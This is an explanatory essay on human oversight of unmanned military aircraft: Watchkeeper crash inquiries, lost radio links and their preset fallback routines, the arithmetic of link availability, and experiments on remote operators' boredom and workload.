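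More practice in a simulator might not have helped. Both the pilot and the captain had spent more hours in simulators than in live flight (78 against 48 for the pilot, 141 against 92 for the captain). A simulator could have prepared them for this failure only if it ran the real landing logic and an instructor had thought to feed it false laser readings.

### WK042 and WK043: two aircraft in Cardigan Bay

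The next two crashes happened away from the runway, so the landing logic was not involved. On 3 February 2017, WK042 crashed into the sea north of West Wales Airport. A combined crew from Thales and UTacS had been testing de-icing equipment, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762*. The entry quotes the official finding that the aircraft stalled because the flight control software was using an inaccurate airspeed, which the management computer had calculated from inaccurate pressure measurements.

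An aircraft like Watchkeeper measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward. The air pressure in the tube is higher than the pressure of the still air around it, and the difference gives the speed. This difference is small at Watchkeeper's speeds. At 65 knots near sea level, it is about 685 pascals, or 0.7% of atmospheric pressure. An error of only 0.1% of atmospheric pressure would make 60 knots look like 65. A computer holding a set speed would slow the aircraft in response, and if the error kept growing, the wing would eventually stall. On a de-icing test, ice or water in a probe is an obvious possible cause of such an error.

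Watchkeeper had two probes feeding duplicate air-data units. This duplication protected against the failure of one part, but bad weather can affect both probes at once. Only one of the probes measured the aircraft's angle of attack, which gives a more direct warning of a stall.

The aircraft's airspeed reading was false on this flight, and the operators' distance from the aircraft probably made the error harder to catch. Their main source for the airspeed was the aircraft's data, which they could compare with GPS ground speed if they knew the wind. A pilot on board might have noticed the controls going slack or the wing beginning to shake, if anyone could feel that in a 500-kilogram aircraft before it stalled. Once the Watchkeeper stalled, its crew had no stick to lower the nose, so recovery depended on the same computer that was working from the false airspeed.

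Seven weeks later, on 24 March, the Army lost WK043 in the same bay, in fair weather. Royal Artillery pilots were training on it under instruction from Thales, and it came down 20 minutes after take-off, according to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*. The inquiry blamed a computer failure and listed inadequate training as a contributory factor.

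If training contributed to the loss, the investigators presumably thought a better-prepared crew could have done something useful even after the computer failed. Twenty minutes into a flight, that might have meant turning back at the first warning or choosing a different emergency command. The crew couldn't have taken the controls, because Watchkeeper's pilots have none. The machine was at fault in both crashes, but only the second finding implies that the crew missed a chance to act.

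Before the panel started work, the ministry told it to examine the rules for conversion training at West Wales Airport. The ministry also told it to look for similarities with WK031 and WK006, but not to investigate known issues any further. These instructions appear in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019).

### WK050: an engine cut at 40 feet

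On 13 June 2018, WK050 landed at West Wales Airport beyond its planned touchdown point and veered to the right. The management computer did not register that the aircraft was on the ground, the opposite of the error in the first two crashes. As the aircraft approached the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and applied power, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet (12 metres).

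The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres past the landing point. It crashed less than a mile from a primary school that was holding its sports day. Nobody was hurt. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* records that firefighters spent about two hours dealing with spilled fuel.

The ministry's report called the engine cut the cause of the accident. A BBC story carried by UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes its finding that if the crew had taken no action, the aircraft would have completed its go-around, and the crew could then have commanded another approach. (Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* has this the wrong way round, with the aircraft saved if the crew had taken control.)

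The computer had failed to register the landing, but climbing was the correct response for an aircraft that had not registered a touchdown and was running out of runway. The pilot had better information about the landing, which probably made it harder to judge that the climb was correct. To someone who has just watched an aircraft touch down, a sudden burst of power and a climb must look like a loss of control. Cutting the engine would have been reasonable while the wheels were still on the runway, especially with no brakes, but a few seconds later, with the aircraft in the air, it guaranteed a crash.

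The pilot would have had only two to eight seconds to recognise a go-around that nobody had ordered, because an aircraft climbing at 300 to 1,000 feet per minute reaches 40 feet in that time. A clear message that the computer was going around, and why, might have been enough. Being on board would also have helped, partly by giving the pilot better information but mainly by removing any temptation to shut down the engine at 40 feet.

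Requiring stronger evidence before the computer accepts a touchdown reduces false alarms in turbulence and cloud, but increases the risk of missing a gentle landing. After WK006 crashed, the inquiry recommended changing the logic to stop the computer registering touchdowns in mid-air. Nothing published about WK050 establishes that such a change caused its missed touchdown. A main-wheel switch, despite its weaknesses, would have been useful in all three cases, the missed touchdown and the two earlier false ones.

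### The contractor, the ministry and the pace of learning

The inquiries found that responsibility extended well beyond the crews. The contractors were responsible for the landing logic. The ministry had required the aircraft to operate from rough strips, which led Thales to drop the wheel switch, and the ministry's regulator had confirmed in 2013 that the design was airworthy. By then the programme was three years behind schedule, partly because software certification proved harder than expected and partly because the technical publications had safety-critical deficiencies and the training courseware contained errors.

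The Army's reference cards and technical manual described different procedures for landing in low cloud, and its documents were inconsistent about when to apply overrides. The panel concluded that having a low-cloud procedure had led the WK006 crew to regard landing in cloud as safe and normal. It classed the decision to fly in that forecast as a contributory factor. The people who approved the flight had checked the weather against the aircraft's official limits and found nothing that prohibited it.

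Three of the investigation reports were completed only after another Watchkeeper had crashed. The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out 22 months after the crash, by which time WK006 had been lost to a closely related fault. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), the panel on WK042 finished its report in April 2018, more than a year after WK043 had crashed in the same bay. The WK043 report dates from 2019, after the loss of WK050.

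Within two months of the A330's pitch-down, Airbus had given Qantas crews a procedure that worked. Watchkeeper's operators also received advice within four months of the first crash, long before the full inquiry reported. But the fault remained in the software, and crews had to avoid it themselves. The WK006 crew had a safety notice, a reference card and an experienced contractor in the station with them, and they still chose the same command as the first crew. If oversight moves from the cockpit to designers and investigators, it works only as fast as they can change the aircraft.

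Outsiders had even less information. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on WK050 under freedom of information law, it blacked out some passages to protect the contractor's commercial interests and others to protect relations with allies. As a result, neither the public nor an engineer writing the same kind of landing logic at another company can fully check the report's reasoning about an aircraft that crashed near a school.

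The WK006 panel had asked for software that could not register a landing while the aircraft was still in the air, advice on planning routes to avoid the sharp nose-down movement, and a review of the risks from false laser readings. In 2019 Thales said it had already addressed the "vast majority" of the recommendations from the Watchkeeper investigations. The ministry said it had acted on the problems and was considering all the recommendations.

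Published values for the crashed aircraft vary. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) valued WK006 at £1 million, whereas the BBC valued WK050 at £6 million, perhaps because its figure included a share of the development costs. In November 2024 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced that the Army would retire Watchkeeper by March 2025.

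## When the radio link fails

The crew of WK006 could have saved their Watchkeeper by pressing one key, an option they would not have had if the data link had failed. *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (Air Force Times, 2018) lists lost link, generator problems and hard landings as key factors in many Predator and Reaper mishaps. Once the link is down, the aircraft follows instructions written before take-off, and nobody can change them.

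### Why links fail

An aircraft's data link consists of a control link up to the aircraft and a data link down from it. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Guzzetti and Schulze, 2008) reproduces a list of hazards in which the loss of each is a separate entry. If only the upward link fails, the crew can watch an error happen but can't correct it. If only the downward link fails, the aircraft may still respond to commands, but the crew have to send them without data from the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), a Predator supporting the war in Afghanistan lost its downward link on 13 May 2009 and never returned to base, and nobody found the wreckage.

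Terrain is the simplest cause of a lost link, because a direct link needs line of sight. An aircraft can also block its own signal. In a steep bank, a wing or the fuselage may come between its antenna and the station, or its satellite dish may be unable to swivel far enough to stay pointed at the satellite. The link usually returns when the turn ends.

A satellite link avoids the hills but adds a satellite, a ground terminal and a long chain of electronics, any of which can fail. One Predator disappeared in 2017 after its satellite link failed. Investigators could not establish why the crew could not restore the link, according to Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds*. The console can also freeze, as it did at Nogales. An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequency.

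Regaining the link helps only if the crew know about it. Defense Daily's *Air Force Predator Crash Linked To Lost Datalink* (2017) reported that after a Predator lost its link on 8 March 2016, control eventually came back, but the ground control station did not alert the crew, and the aircraft crashed.

### What the aircraft does next

Lost-link profiles differ between types, and many skip some of these steps, but a full one looks roughly like this.

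| Step | What the aircraft does | What somebody decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stops receiving the station's regular "heartbeat" messages | How many missed messages count as a failure |
| Timer | Carries on as before in case the link returns | How long to wait |
| Warning | Changes its transponder code to tell controllers that the link is down | Whether the transponder does this by itself |
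| Climb | Climbs to a set altitude, where hills are less likely to block the signal | The altitude, which depends on the area |
| Route | Flies to a series of waypoints | Which towns and airways the route crosses |
| Loiter | Circles or flies a loop | Where, and for how long |
| Reconnection | Keeps its receiver on while the crew try other radios or another station | Which stations are ready to take over |
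| Ending | Lands itself, or flies until the fuel runs out | Where it comes down |

The last column contains most of the judgement a pilot would exercise in the same situation. An Air Force spokesman quoted by Inside Defense likewise said that a lost link is not necessarily a loss of control, because crews program flight paths in advance. That is fair as long as the programmed path still suits the situation. If a thunderstorm has moved onto the route since take-off, nobody can send the aircraft a new route.

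AeroSafety World's *First, Do No Harm* (2015) describes a small university aircraft that lost its radio link during a test flight in Tennessee in March 2012. When a ten-second timer ran out, the aircraft flew its lost-link procedure and landed itself undamaged. The crew couldn't find the cause, and an hour of testing on the ground showed no fault. On a later flight that day, the link failed three more times, the last on final approach. The crew regained it each time, landed the aircraft manually and stopped flying until someone could fix the problem.

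If the timer is too short, the aircraft turns for home at every brief loss of signal, but if it is too long, the aircraft flies on unsupervised. *FAA/Skyward Memorandum of Agreement (MOA) Bimonthly Report* (O'Neill and Dulal, 2022) described tests in which Skyward, a drone company owned by Verizon, controlled three types of small aircraft over the mobile phone network. All three had ten-second timers and, at their usual speeds, would travel 115 to 160 metres in that time. A message typically took 0.43 seconds to go from the aircraft to the station and back, but the slowest took almost 20 seconds. A delay that long could have set off the timer even though the link was still carrying messages.

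On larger aircraft the wait can be much longer. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively simulated a Predator-like aircraft that turned for home either one minute or eight minutes after losing its link. At its cruising speed of 110 knots, it would travel about two nautical miles in one minute and nearly 15 in eight.

One experiment tested whether the choice of procedure after a lost link made air traffic controllers' work harder. Twelve retired controllers managed busy traffic near Los Angeles, with one unmanned aircraft among the airliners. In different runs, that aircraft turned back after losing its link, held its programmed course, made an emergency landing or had no problem. None of the procedures made a significant difference to the controllers' workload or to how often aircraft came too close together, although the researchers had expected sudden turns and descents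 to cause the most trouble. Aircraft came too close together 0.83 times per run on average when the unmanned aircraft turned back after a minute, compared with 0.60 times across all runs.

With only 12 controllers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The conditions were also favourable, because the remote pilot followed a script and contacted the controller as soon as something went wrong, and the aircraft always did what its program specified. Controllers can probably cope with a fairly wide range of lost-link procedures if somebody tells them which one to expect.

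### The border patrol's profiles

When the NTSB investigated the Nogales crash, near the Mexican border, it also found problems in how CBP prepared its lost-link profiles. Those problems would have mattered even if the engine had kept running.

A contractor called Organizational Strategies wrote the profiles, and CBP accepted them as proposed. Each was a loop of positions and altitudes. The planners had no standard, safety-based method for choosing the route, and they gave too little thought to keeping it away from towns and valuable property. The route mattered because the five-ton aircraft could not land without a link. If the crew never regained control, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along the loop.

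The lost-link profiles were complicated, and pilots did not know which way the aircraft would initially fly after losing its link. They could also leave an old altitude in the program. One pilot entered the lost-link altitude at the start of the mission, as required, but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. He didn't understand that if the link failed, the aircraft could descend below its reserved airspace and into other traffic. The lower altitude also reduced the chance of restoring a line-of-sight link.

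CBP had also revised some profiles and written new ones without giving them to air traffic control, although it was supposed to. A controller moving other aircraft out of the way might therefore have cleared the wrong route.

The board recommended routes that kept the risk to people on the ground low, gave the crew the best chance of reconnecting and ended where the aircraft could crash safely if all else failed. It also wanted CBP to train pilots in what the aircraft would do, and to find a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link. Only the engine restart required new equipment. A planner who checked a population map, or a pilot who asked where the aircraft would go, could have caught most of the other problems before take-off.

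### Who could still act

On 14 January 2005, the computer control system used by a Predator crew in Southwest Asia malfunctioned about eight and a half hours into a flight. The crew rebooted both control stations and permanently lost the link to the aircraft. The aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed, about 21 hours after take-off. The U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005) attributes the loss mainly to a hardware failure and to the crew following the wrong procedure for rebooting.

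The pilot and sensor operator were the last people to affect that flight, and they did so by rebooting. For the next twelve and a half hours, nobody could control the aircraft. The crew of Qantas 72 had two minutes to make a diagnosis. Here there was ample time to consult the Predator's engineers, but they would have had no way to send the aircraft a correction. Since it was still flying, a pilot on board could very probably have landed it, which makes this one of the clearest cases of distance weakening oversight.

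In September 2009 the Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers after losing control of it on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft had stopped responding and was heading for the border with Tajikistan. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), it had failed to follow its safety protocols, so the instructions written before the flight did not help either. An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine for *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that commanders ordered the shootdown only after exhausting every option for regaining control.

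An F-15E fighter then hit the Reaper's engine with a missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, published soon afterwards, credits the manned aircraft with bringing it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that, according to leaked Pentagon documents reported by the New York Times, the Reaper's pilot regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered it into a remote mountainside. If so, a human was controlling the aircraft again before it crashed, but without an engine the pilot could decide little except where it came down.

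The Navy had a milder version of the problem on 2 August 2010. A Fire Scout, the type of unmanned helicopter that had once shut down its engine at 500 feet, lost its link 75 minutes after leaving Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it should have returned to base but flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. It flew 23 miles before its operators restored the link from another ground control station and landed it safely. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put the helicopter about 40 miles from the capital.

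The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and cancelled the routine. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Such faults are hard to find because a tester can cut the link a hundred times without hitting the moment that triggers them. The operators had given a normal command and had no reason to expect it to cancel the routine.

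In this case, the operators at the second station were the last supervisors. The helicopter's transponder was signalling lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA throughout, so controllers knew what to expect. Afterwards, the Navy restricted the fleet's flying and modified the software.

The loss of Russia's S-70 on 5 October 2024 looked more like that of the Reaper. The S-70 Okhotnik is an unmanned combat aircraft of more than 20 tonnes, designed to fly with the crewed Su-57 fighter. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* describes two vapour trails crossing near Kostyantynivka, about 20 kilometres from the front line, followed by a flash. According to the BBC, the second aircraft was apparently an Su-57, although Jennings cautions in *Ukraine conflict* that the video does not confirm the type.

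Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials as saying that the S-70 had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety. But the wreckage included munitions, which suggests that the S-70 was on a combat mission. Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (2024) reports that British intelligence also believed the Russians had lost control of it, and RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) says it had flown uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. Analysts told the BBC that Ukrainian jamming was a possible cause, but nobody has established this.

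The last person to oversee the S-70 was apparently the pilot of the other aircraft, or whoever ordered that pilot to shoot it down. The pilot may have tried to restore contact first. A missile could stop the S-70 but could not bring it back under control, and this one was fired too late to keep the wreckage out of Ukrainian hands.

The most recent large aircraft to signal a lost link before crashing was a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a relative of the Global Hawk. On 9 April 2026, while returning to Sicily over the Persian Gulf, it transmitted 7400, the transponder code for a lost link. It descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before its signal vanished, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026). The code reportedly changed to 7700, for a general emergency, before the signal was lost. Later that month,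 The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) reported that the Navy had confirmed the crash.

An average descent of more than 2,800 feet per minute could be a programmed manoeuvre or a sign of a serious problem. TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone crash in the Middle East finally confirmed* points out that an emergency code gives no information about the emergency, and the Navy declined to give Breaking Defense any details. The lost link may have caused the crash, or another failure may have caused both.

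### How often it happens

Military mishap figures leave out aircraft that lost their link and returned. The FAA has collected better data from public bodies that fly unmanned aircraft in the United States. AeroSafety World published the totals for fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and the rates below are calculated from them.

| Operator | Flight hours | Lost links | Per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | 4,227 | 36 | 8.5 |
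| Universities | 1,693 | 13 | 7.7 |
| NASA | 1,664 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Police and FBI | 582 | None listed | – |
| Department of Commerce | 56 | 2 | 36 |
| All, including four smaller groups | 8,447 | 72 | 8.5 |

That is one lost link every 117 hours, or one in about 260 flights. The differences between the three largest operators could easily be due to chance, and the Commerce rate is based on two events. The police figure is more surprising, because at the average rate the police would have lost the link about five times. Their flights lasted 17 minutes on average, so the aircraft may have stayed close to the control station, or the police may not have reported every brief dropout.

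These counts don't show how long the outages lasted. O'Neill and Dulal measured time instead, and found that Skyward's aircraft had a full control link 98.22% of the time over 274 flights and 165 hours in the winter of 2021–22. At that rate, 165 hours of flying would include almost three hours without a full link. The percentage excludes flights in which crews deliberately flew through known gaps in coverage. All the flying was over urban areas, and no aircraft went much more than a kilometre from its station.

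The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because a missed heartbeat lowers Skyward's percentage, but an outage had to last ten seconds to start the lost-link procedure. Neither set is a good guide to a Reaper on a satellite link.

### What 72 seconds are worth

Suppose a military link does much better than Skyward's and works 99.9% of the time. A 20-hour flight lasts 72,000 seconds, so the crew are without control for 72 of them. (At Skyward's 98.22%, it would be more than 21 minutes.)

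Those 72 seconds matter only if the aircraft needs correcting during them. If it makes an error requiring human help once every 1,000 hours, a 20-hour flight has about a 2% chance of such an error. Assuming errors are no more likely when the link is down, the error has a 0.1% chance of starting during the outage, so the two coincide on about one flight in 50,000.

It also matters how the 72 seconds are spread out. If the crew have ten seconds to correct an error, 72 separate one-second gaps will hardly ever stop them, but a single 72-second gap will if the error starts in its first 62 seconds. An average over a whole fleet can also hide a few very long outages. The Predator lost in 2005 spent twelve and a half hours without a link. That one flight would use up the 0.1% allowance for 12,500 flight hours, or 625 flights of 20 hours each.

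The larger problem is that the calculation multiplies the two probabilities, which is valid only if errors and outages are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a generator failure can also cut power to the radio, so the aircraft loses its supervisor just as it has an emergency.

Suppose that one error in ten also cuts the link. The crew would then have no link in about 10% of errors, a hundred times the earlier rate, and this would happen on one flight in 500 instead of one in 50,000. If each of these outages lasted ten minutes, together they would lower availability by less than 0.002 percentage points. An operator who tracks only availability would still see 99.9% and would not notice the problem.

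At Nogales, the aircraft also lost its satellite link because its engine had stopped. The crew had two consoles and two kinds of radio, but the backup was already incomplete before take-off. The NTSB found that the second console's satellite control, which the crew ended up needing, had been out of order because of an unresolved component fault. It also found that CBP had no list of equipment that had to be working before a flight.

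Other shared causes are less obvious. An aircraft that rolls out of control may swing its antenna away from the station just when the pilot needs the link. Skyward's aircraft were typically 230 metres from their stations, but every message travelled through the same Verizon core network site, whether the aircraft was in Florida, California or Missouri, so a failure there could have cut off all of them at once.

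Engineers can remove some of these connections, for example by giving the radio its own battery or adding a second radio with a separate antenna and power supply. To find them, engineers have to ask what else stops working when each part fails, because measuring the link on flights where everything else works won't reveal them.

### Jamming and the case for autonomy

Jamming is the worst case for the 72-second calculation because an enemy chooses when it happens. The enemy jams the link when the aircraft approaches something they want to protect, which is also when the aircraft may be about to release a weapon and when a mistake would be most serious.

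Jamming is a strong argument for putting more decisions on board. An aircraft that needs frequent commands becomes useless, or a danger to its own side, as soon as somebody jams its receiver. Designers can instead protect the link by using narrow beams or switching frequencies rapidly. A crewed aircraft nearby can also relay the signal. An aviation expert suggested to the BBC that the Su-57 may have been doing this for the S-70. In Ukraine, both sides have flown small attack drones on long fibre-optic cables, which a radio jammer can't affect. But a cable limits the range and can snag, and a relay aircraft exposes its crew to the danger that the unmanned aircraft was supposed to spare them.

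A lost-link profile is already a modest form of autonomy, but most aircraft need satellite positioning to follow one, and jammers can block that as well as the radio link. In July 2011 a small police aircraft in Florida lost its GPS signal and could do little more than stay upright while the wind carried it towards trees. Its pilot still had a link and shut down the engine over tall grass and shrubs, according to AeroSafety World. Without the link, it would have kept drifting. An aircraft that has to survive the loss of both signals must navigate by camera or inertial sensors, and an aircraft that can do this can do much more than fly home.

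How much oversight people lose when the link fails depends on what the aircraft is allowed to do while it is out of contact. If it turns back, it will soon return to where people can reach it, and if it doesn't appear, the crew will know something may be wrong. If it continues the mission, the crew can't tell whether it is doing well or heading for the wrong target, and they can't recall it if civilians arrive or the order changes. Its developers may not learn about an error unless the aircraft brings back a recording.

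If an aircraft gains authority to act on its own when its link fails, an enemy with a jammer can decide when human supervision ends. A more cautious design reduces the aircraft's authority instead. Without a link, it may not choose a new target or leave a fixed area, and after a set time it must return home or come down somewhere empty. But a cheap jammer can then turn back every aircraft that comes near it, which a commander in a war may not accept. The people who set these limits must decide before take-off how much to trust the software, because they cannot change the limits after the link fails.

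## Experiments on the remote supervisor's workload

A data link is useful only if someone at the console is paying attention. This is difficult on a long flight because the aircraft may need no input for hours, and then the crew may suddenly have too much to do. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with simulated aircraft.

### Long shifts with little to do

Predator crews work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting, according to the MIT News article *Driving drones can be a drag*. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote an interview in which one pilot described the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake".

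Merlin cites a survey of 66 Predator pilots, nearly half of whom had fatigue that impaired their work. Forty percent reported a moderate to high likelihood of falling asleep at the console while operating an armed aircraft. These are the pilots' own estimates, and they don't separate the effects of boredom from those of lost sleep. But the pilots scored higher for mental fatigue than the sensor operators, so the pilot's task may be part of the cause.

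Crews on board also get bored. In 2009 the crew of Northwest flight 188 flew 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, before they noticed. Boredom seems to come mainly from automation, and working at a distance from the aircraft may make it only a little worse.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) tested how people cope with four hours of supervising vehicles that need little attention. Hart's MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched a map for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The software did the planning and prompted the participant to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. There were only four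 targets to find, and one became available each hour.

Participants sat three to a room with snacks, their own phones and books, and a second screen with internet access, while cameras recorded them. Software failures ruined the data from nine of the 39 participants, which left 30 people aged 19 to 32.

The required work took 1.87% of the session on average, or about four and a half minutes. Participants also chose to add searches and ask for new plans, which raised the time they were busy to about 11% in every group. Even so, they were distracted for 44% of the session, meaning they weren't looking at the simulation at all. They gave it their full attention for 34% of the time and watched it while doing something else for the other 22%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

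Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts also generally decreased over the four hours. If so, people were answering prompts faster while watching less, perhaps because they had learned how little they needed to watch. Watching less works for events that the system prompts people about.

Participants who did more of the invented work found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found, which the software did best without interruption. Each extra percentage point of time spent using the interface was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points in tracking. This is only a correlation, but a bored supervisor may well interfere with automation that is working properly.

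### Who did well

The best performer was a 19-year-old student who did not play video games. She gave the simulation her full attention for 75% of the session and spent only 12% of it distracted. The runner-up scored almost as well despite being distracted for 37% of the time. He spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. (Mkrtchyan and colleagues say he was distracted 45% of the time. They seem to have swapped this with Hart's figure for his full attention.)

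Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. The second-best performer is a good example, but the rest of the data suggest that attention mattered only modestly in this task. Hart's eight best performers were distracted for 41% of the time on average, compared with 44% for all participants, and two of the eight were distracted for about 70%. The correlation between full attention and performance was 0.37, just short of statistical significance.

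Participants also lost only a little of their score for finding a target a minute late, whereas a delay that long can be much more serious in an aircraft emergency. The runner-up looked up 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds. If his glances were brief and evenly spaced, and no alarm sounded, he would have looked up in time for about a quarter of faults that allowed 21 seconds, as the Reaper's loss of power at Syracuse did, and about two-thirds of faults that allowed 58 seconds, as on the Watchkeeper WK006. He would then still have had to diagnose and correct the fault.

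Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to make other people switch attention as he had. Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour sessions with a similar simulation, one of them with chimes that sounded more often and then less often in a cycle. The chimes had no measurable effect on attention, and scores were slightly lower with them. Some students were already watching the screen when a chime sounded and wondered what they had missed. The most distracted student scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them, but he was only one person, and his own score was higher without them.

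These students were distracted for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment. They earned more per session ($200 rather than $125), and most scored low on a test of how easily people get bored. Either could explain part of the difference. Because the two results are so far apart, the 44% figure can't be assumed to hold for people who supervise machines in general.

Choosing the right people might therefore help more than chimes. MIT News reported that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the first experiment, but the follow-up found only a marginal link with performance. Cummings, who led the research, also warned that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon.

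### Changing crews during a flight

A tired crew on the ground can hand the aircraft over to a rested crew and go home, whereas relief pilots on long-haul airliners have to rest on board. If attention declines as quickly as it did in Hart's experiment, remote crews could change every two or three hours.

Each crew change has a drawback, because the new crew did not see what the aircraft was doing before they took over. In the 2016 Reaper accident in Nevada, an autopilot setting was making the aircraft climb, and the replacement crew took the climb for a malfunction. The previous crew might have recognised the cause immediately.

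Shorter shifts mean more handovers. A 24-hour flight needs one handover with 12-hour shifts, five with four-hour shifts and 11 with two-hour shifts. If one handover in 100 omitted something important (an invented rate), this would happen on 1% of flights with 12-hour shifts, about 5% with four-hour shifts and about 10% with two-hour shifts. Shortening shifts therefore involves a trade-off, and the best length depends on how good the handovers are.

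Operators can improve crew handovers by changing the pilot and sensor operator at different times, so that one person in the station always knows what has happened. The console can also list every setting that differs from normal, which would probably have helped the Nevada crew.

A newcomer can also see what the current crew has missed, as the instructor did at Nogales.

### One pilot, two aircraft

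Remote pilots can also have too much work. One pilot, who had only one aircraft, told Merlin's source that "sometimes you're drowning in information". In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) measured the effect of giving a pilot two aircraft.

Researchers tested 36 student pilots at the University of Illinois. (The paper's abstract lists 24, but the methods and statistics fit 36.) On each leg of a mission, the pilot flew to a building and described the military vehicles around it. On the way, the pilot searched the camera image for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for faults. A fault disappeared after about 30 seconds if the pilot missed it.

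One group steered by hand and had to read everything from the screen. A second group also steered by hand, but heard their instructions read aloud and heard an alarm for each gauge fault. The third group had no audio, but an autopilot flew the aircraft to the coordinates they typed in. Each pilot flew one mission with one aircraft and another with two.

| | By hand: one aircraft | By hand: two | Audio: one | Audio: two | Autopilot: one | Autopilot: two |
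|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge faults noticed | 85% | 73% | 92% | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| Seconds to notice a fault | 7.2 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Hidden bunkers found | 57% | 40% | 45% | 28% | 92% | 79% |

Pilots without either aid missed 15% of gauge faults with one aircraft and 27% with two. If each aircraft has faults at the same rate, two aircraft have twice as many, so a pilot flying two would miss 3.6 times as many faults as a pilot flying one.

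With audio alarms, pilots monitored the gauges almost as well with two aircraft as with one. But the alarms did not signal bunkers, and these pilots found only 28% of them with two aircraft. The autopilot freed pilots to look at the ground, and they found 79% of the bunkers even with two aircraft, although they took longer to notice gauge faults than pilots with alarms did.

Designers can add an alarm only for a fault they foresee. To notice any other problem, the supervisor needs time to look around, which the autopilot provided. But the pilots knew there were bunkers to find, and somebody watching for a problem that nobody had described would presumably do worse.

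The pilots kept up their main task when they had two aircraft, steering as accurately as with one and describing the buildings about as quickly and correctly. A manager who counted only completed missions would have concluded that the second aircraft did not hurt their performance.

### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

Wickens and colleagues compared their results with three theories of attention. Under the strictest, a person does one thing at a time, so a 20-second task and a 10-second task always take 30 seconds together. Under the second, tasks draw on a shared pool of mental effort, and an easy task can overlap with a hard one. Under the third, tasks draw on several pools, so a listening task interferes less with a visual task than a second visual task would. The success of the alarms supports the third theory, but Wickens and colleagues found that no single theory explained all the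 data.

In an earlier experiment, alarms did not help pilots who were closely inspecting a target. The pilots could hear the tone but did not turn their attention to the fault. The Reaper crew at Kanoya may have had the same problem when they did not act on their warnings.

These alarms were always right. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where pilots looked when the alarms were less reliable. One group had no alarms, one had perfect alarms, and two had alarms that were 60% reliable. The errors were false alarms for one of those two groups and missed faults for the other.

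Pilots whose alarms missed faults spent more time checking the gauges themselves and had less time to watch the ground. Pilots who heard false alarms were slower to look at the gauges when an alarm sounded. A designer can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, so the choice determines which part of the job suffers.

False alarms also add up across a fleet. If each aircraft produces one every ten hours, a pilot with one aircraft hears about one per shift, while a supervisor with 20 hears one every half hour. The supervisor may therefore learn to ignore an alarm that works well for a single aircraft.

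### Giving back a sense of touch

Touch, like hearing, might relieve the eyes. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this at Cranfield University in England in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone through four camera views. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached from 50 metres away. In some trials, participants also wore a vest whose 40 small vibrating motors indicated the direction of each approaching vehicle. In others, the screens were off and they had only the vest.

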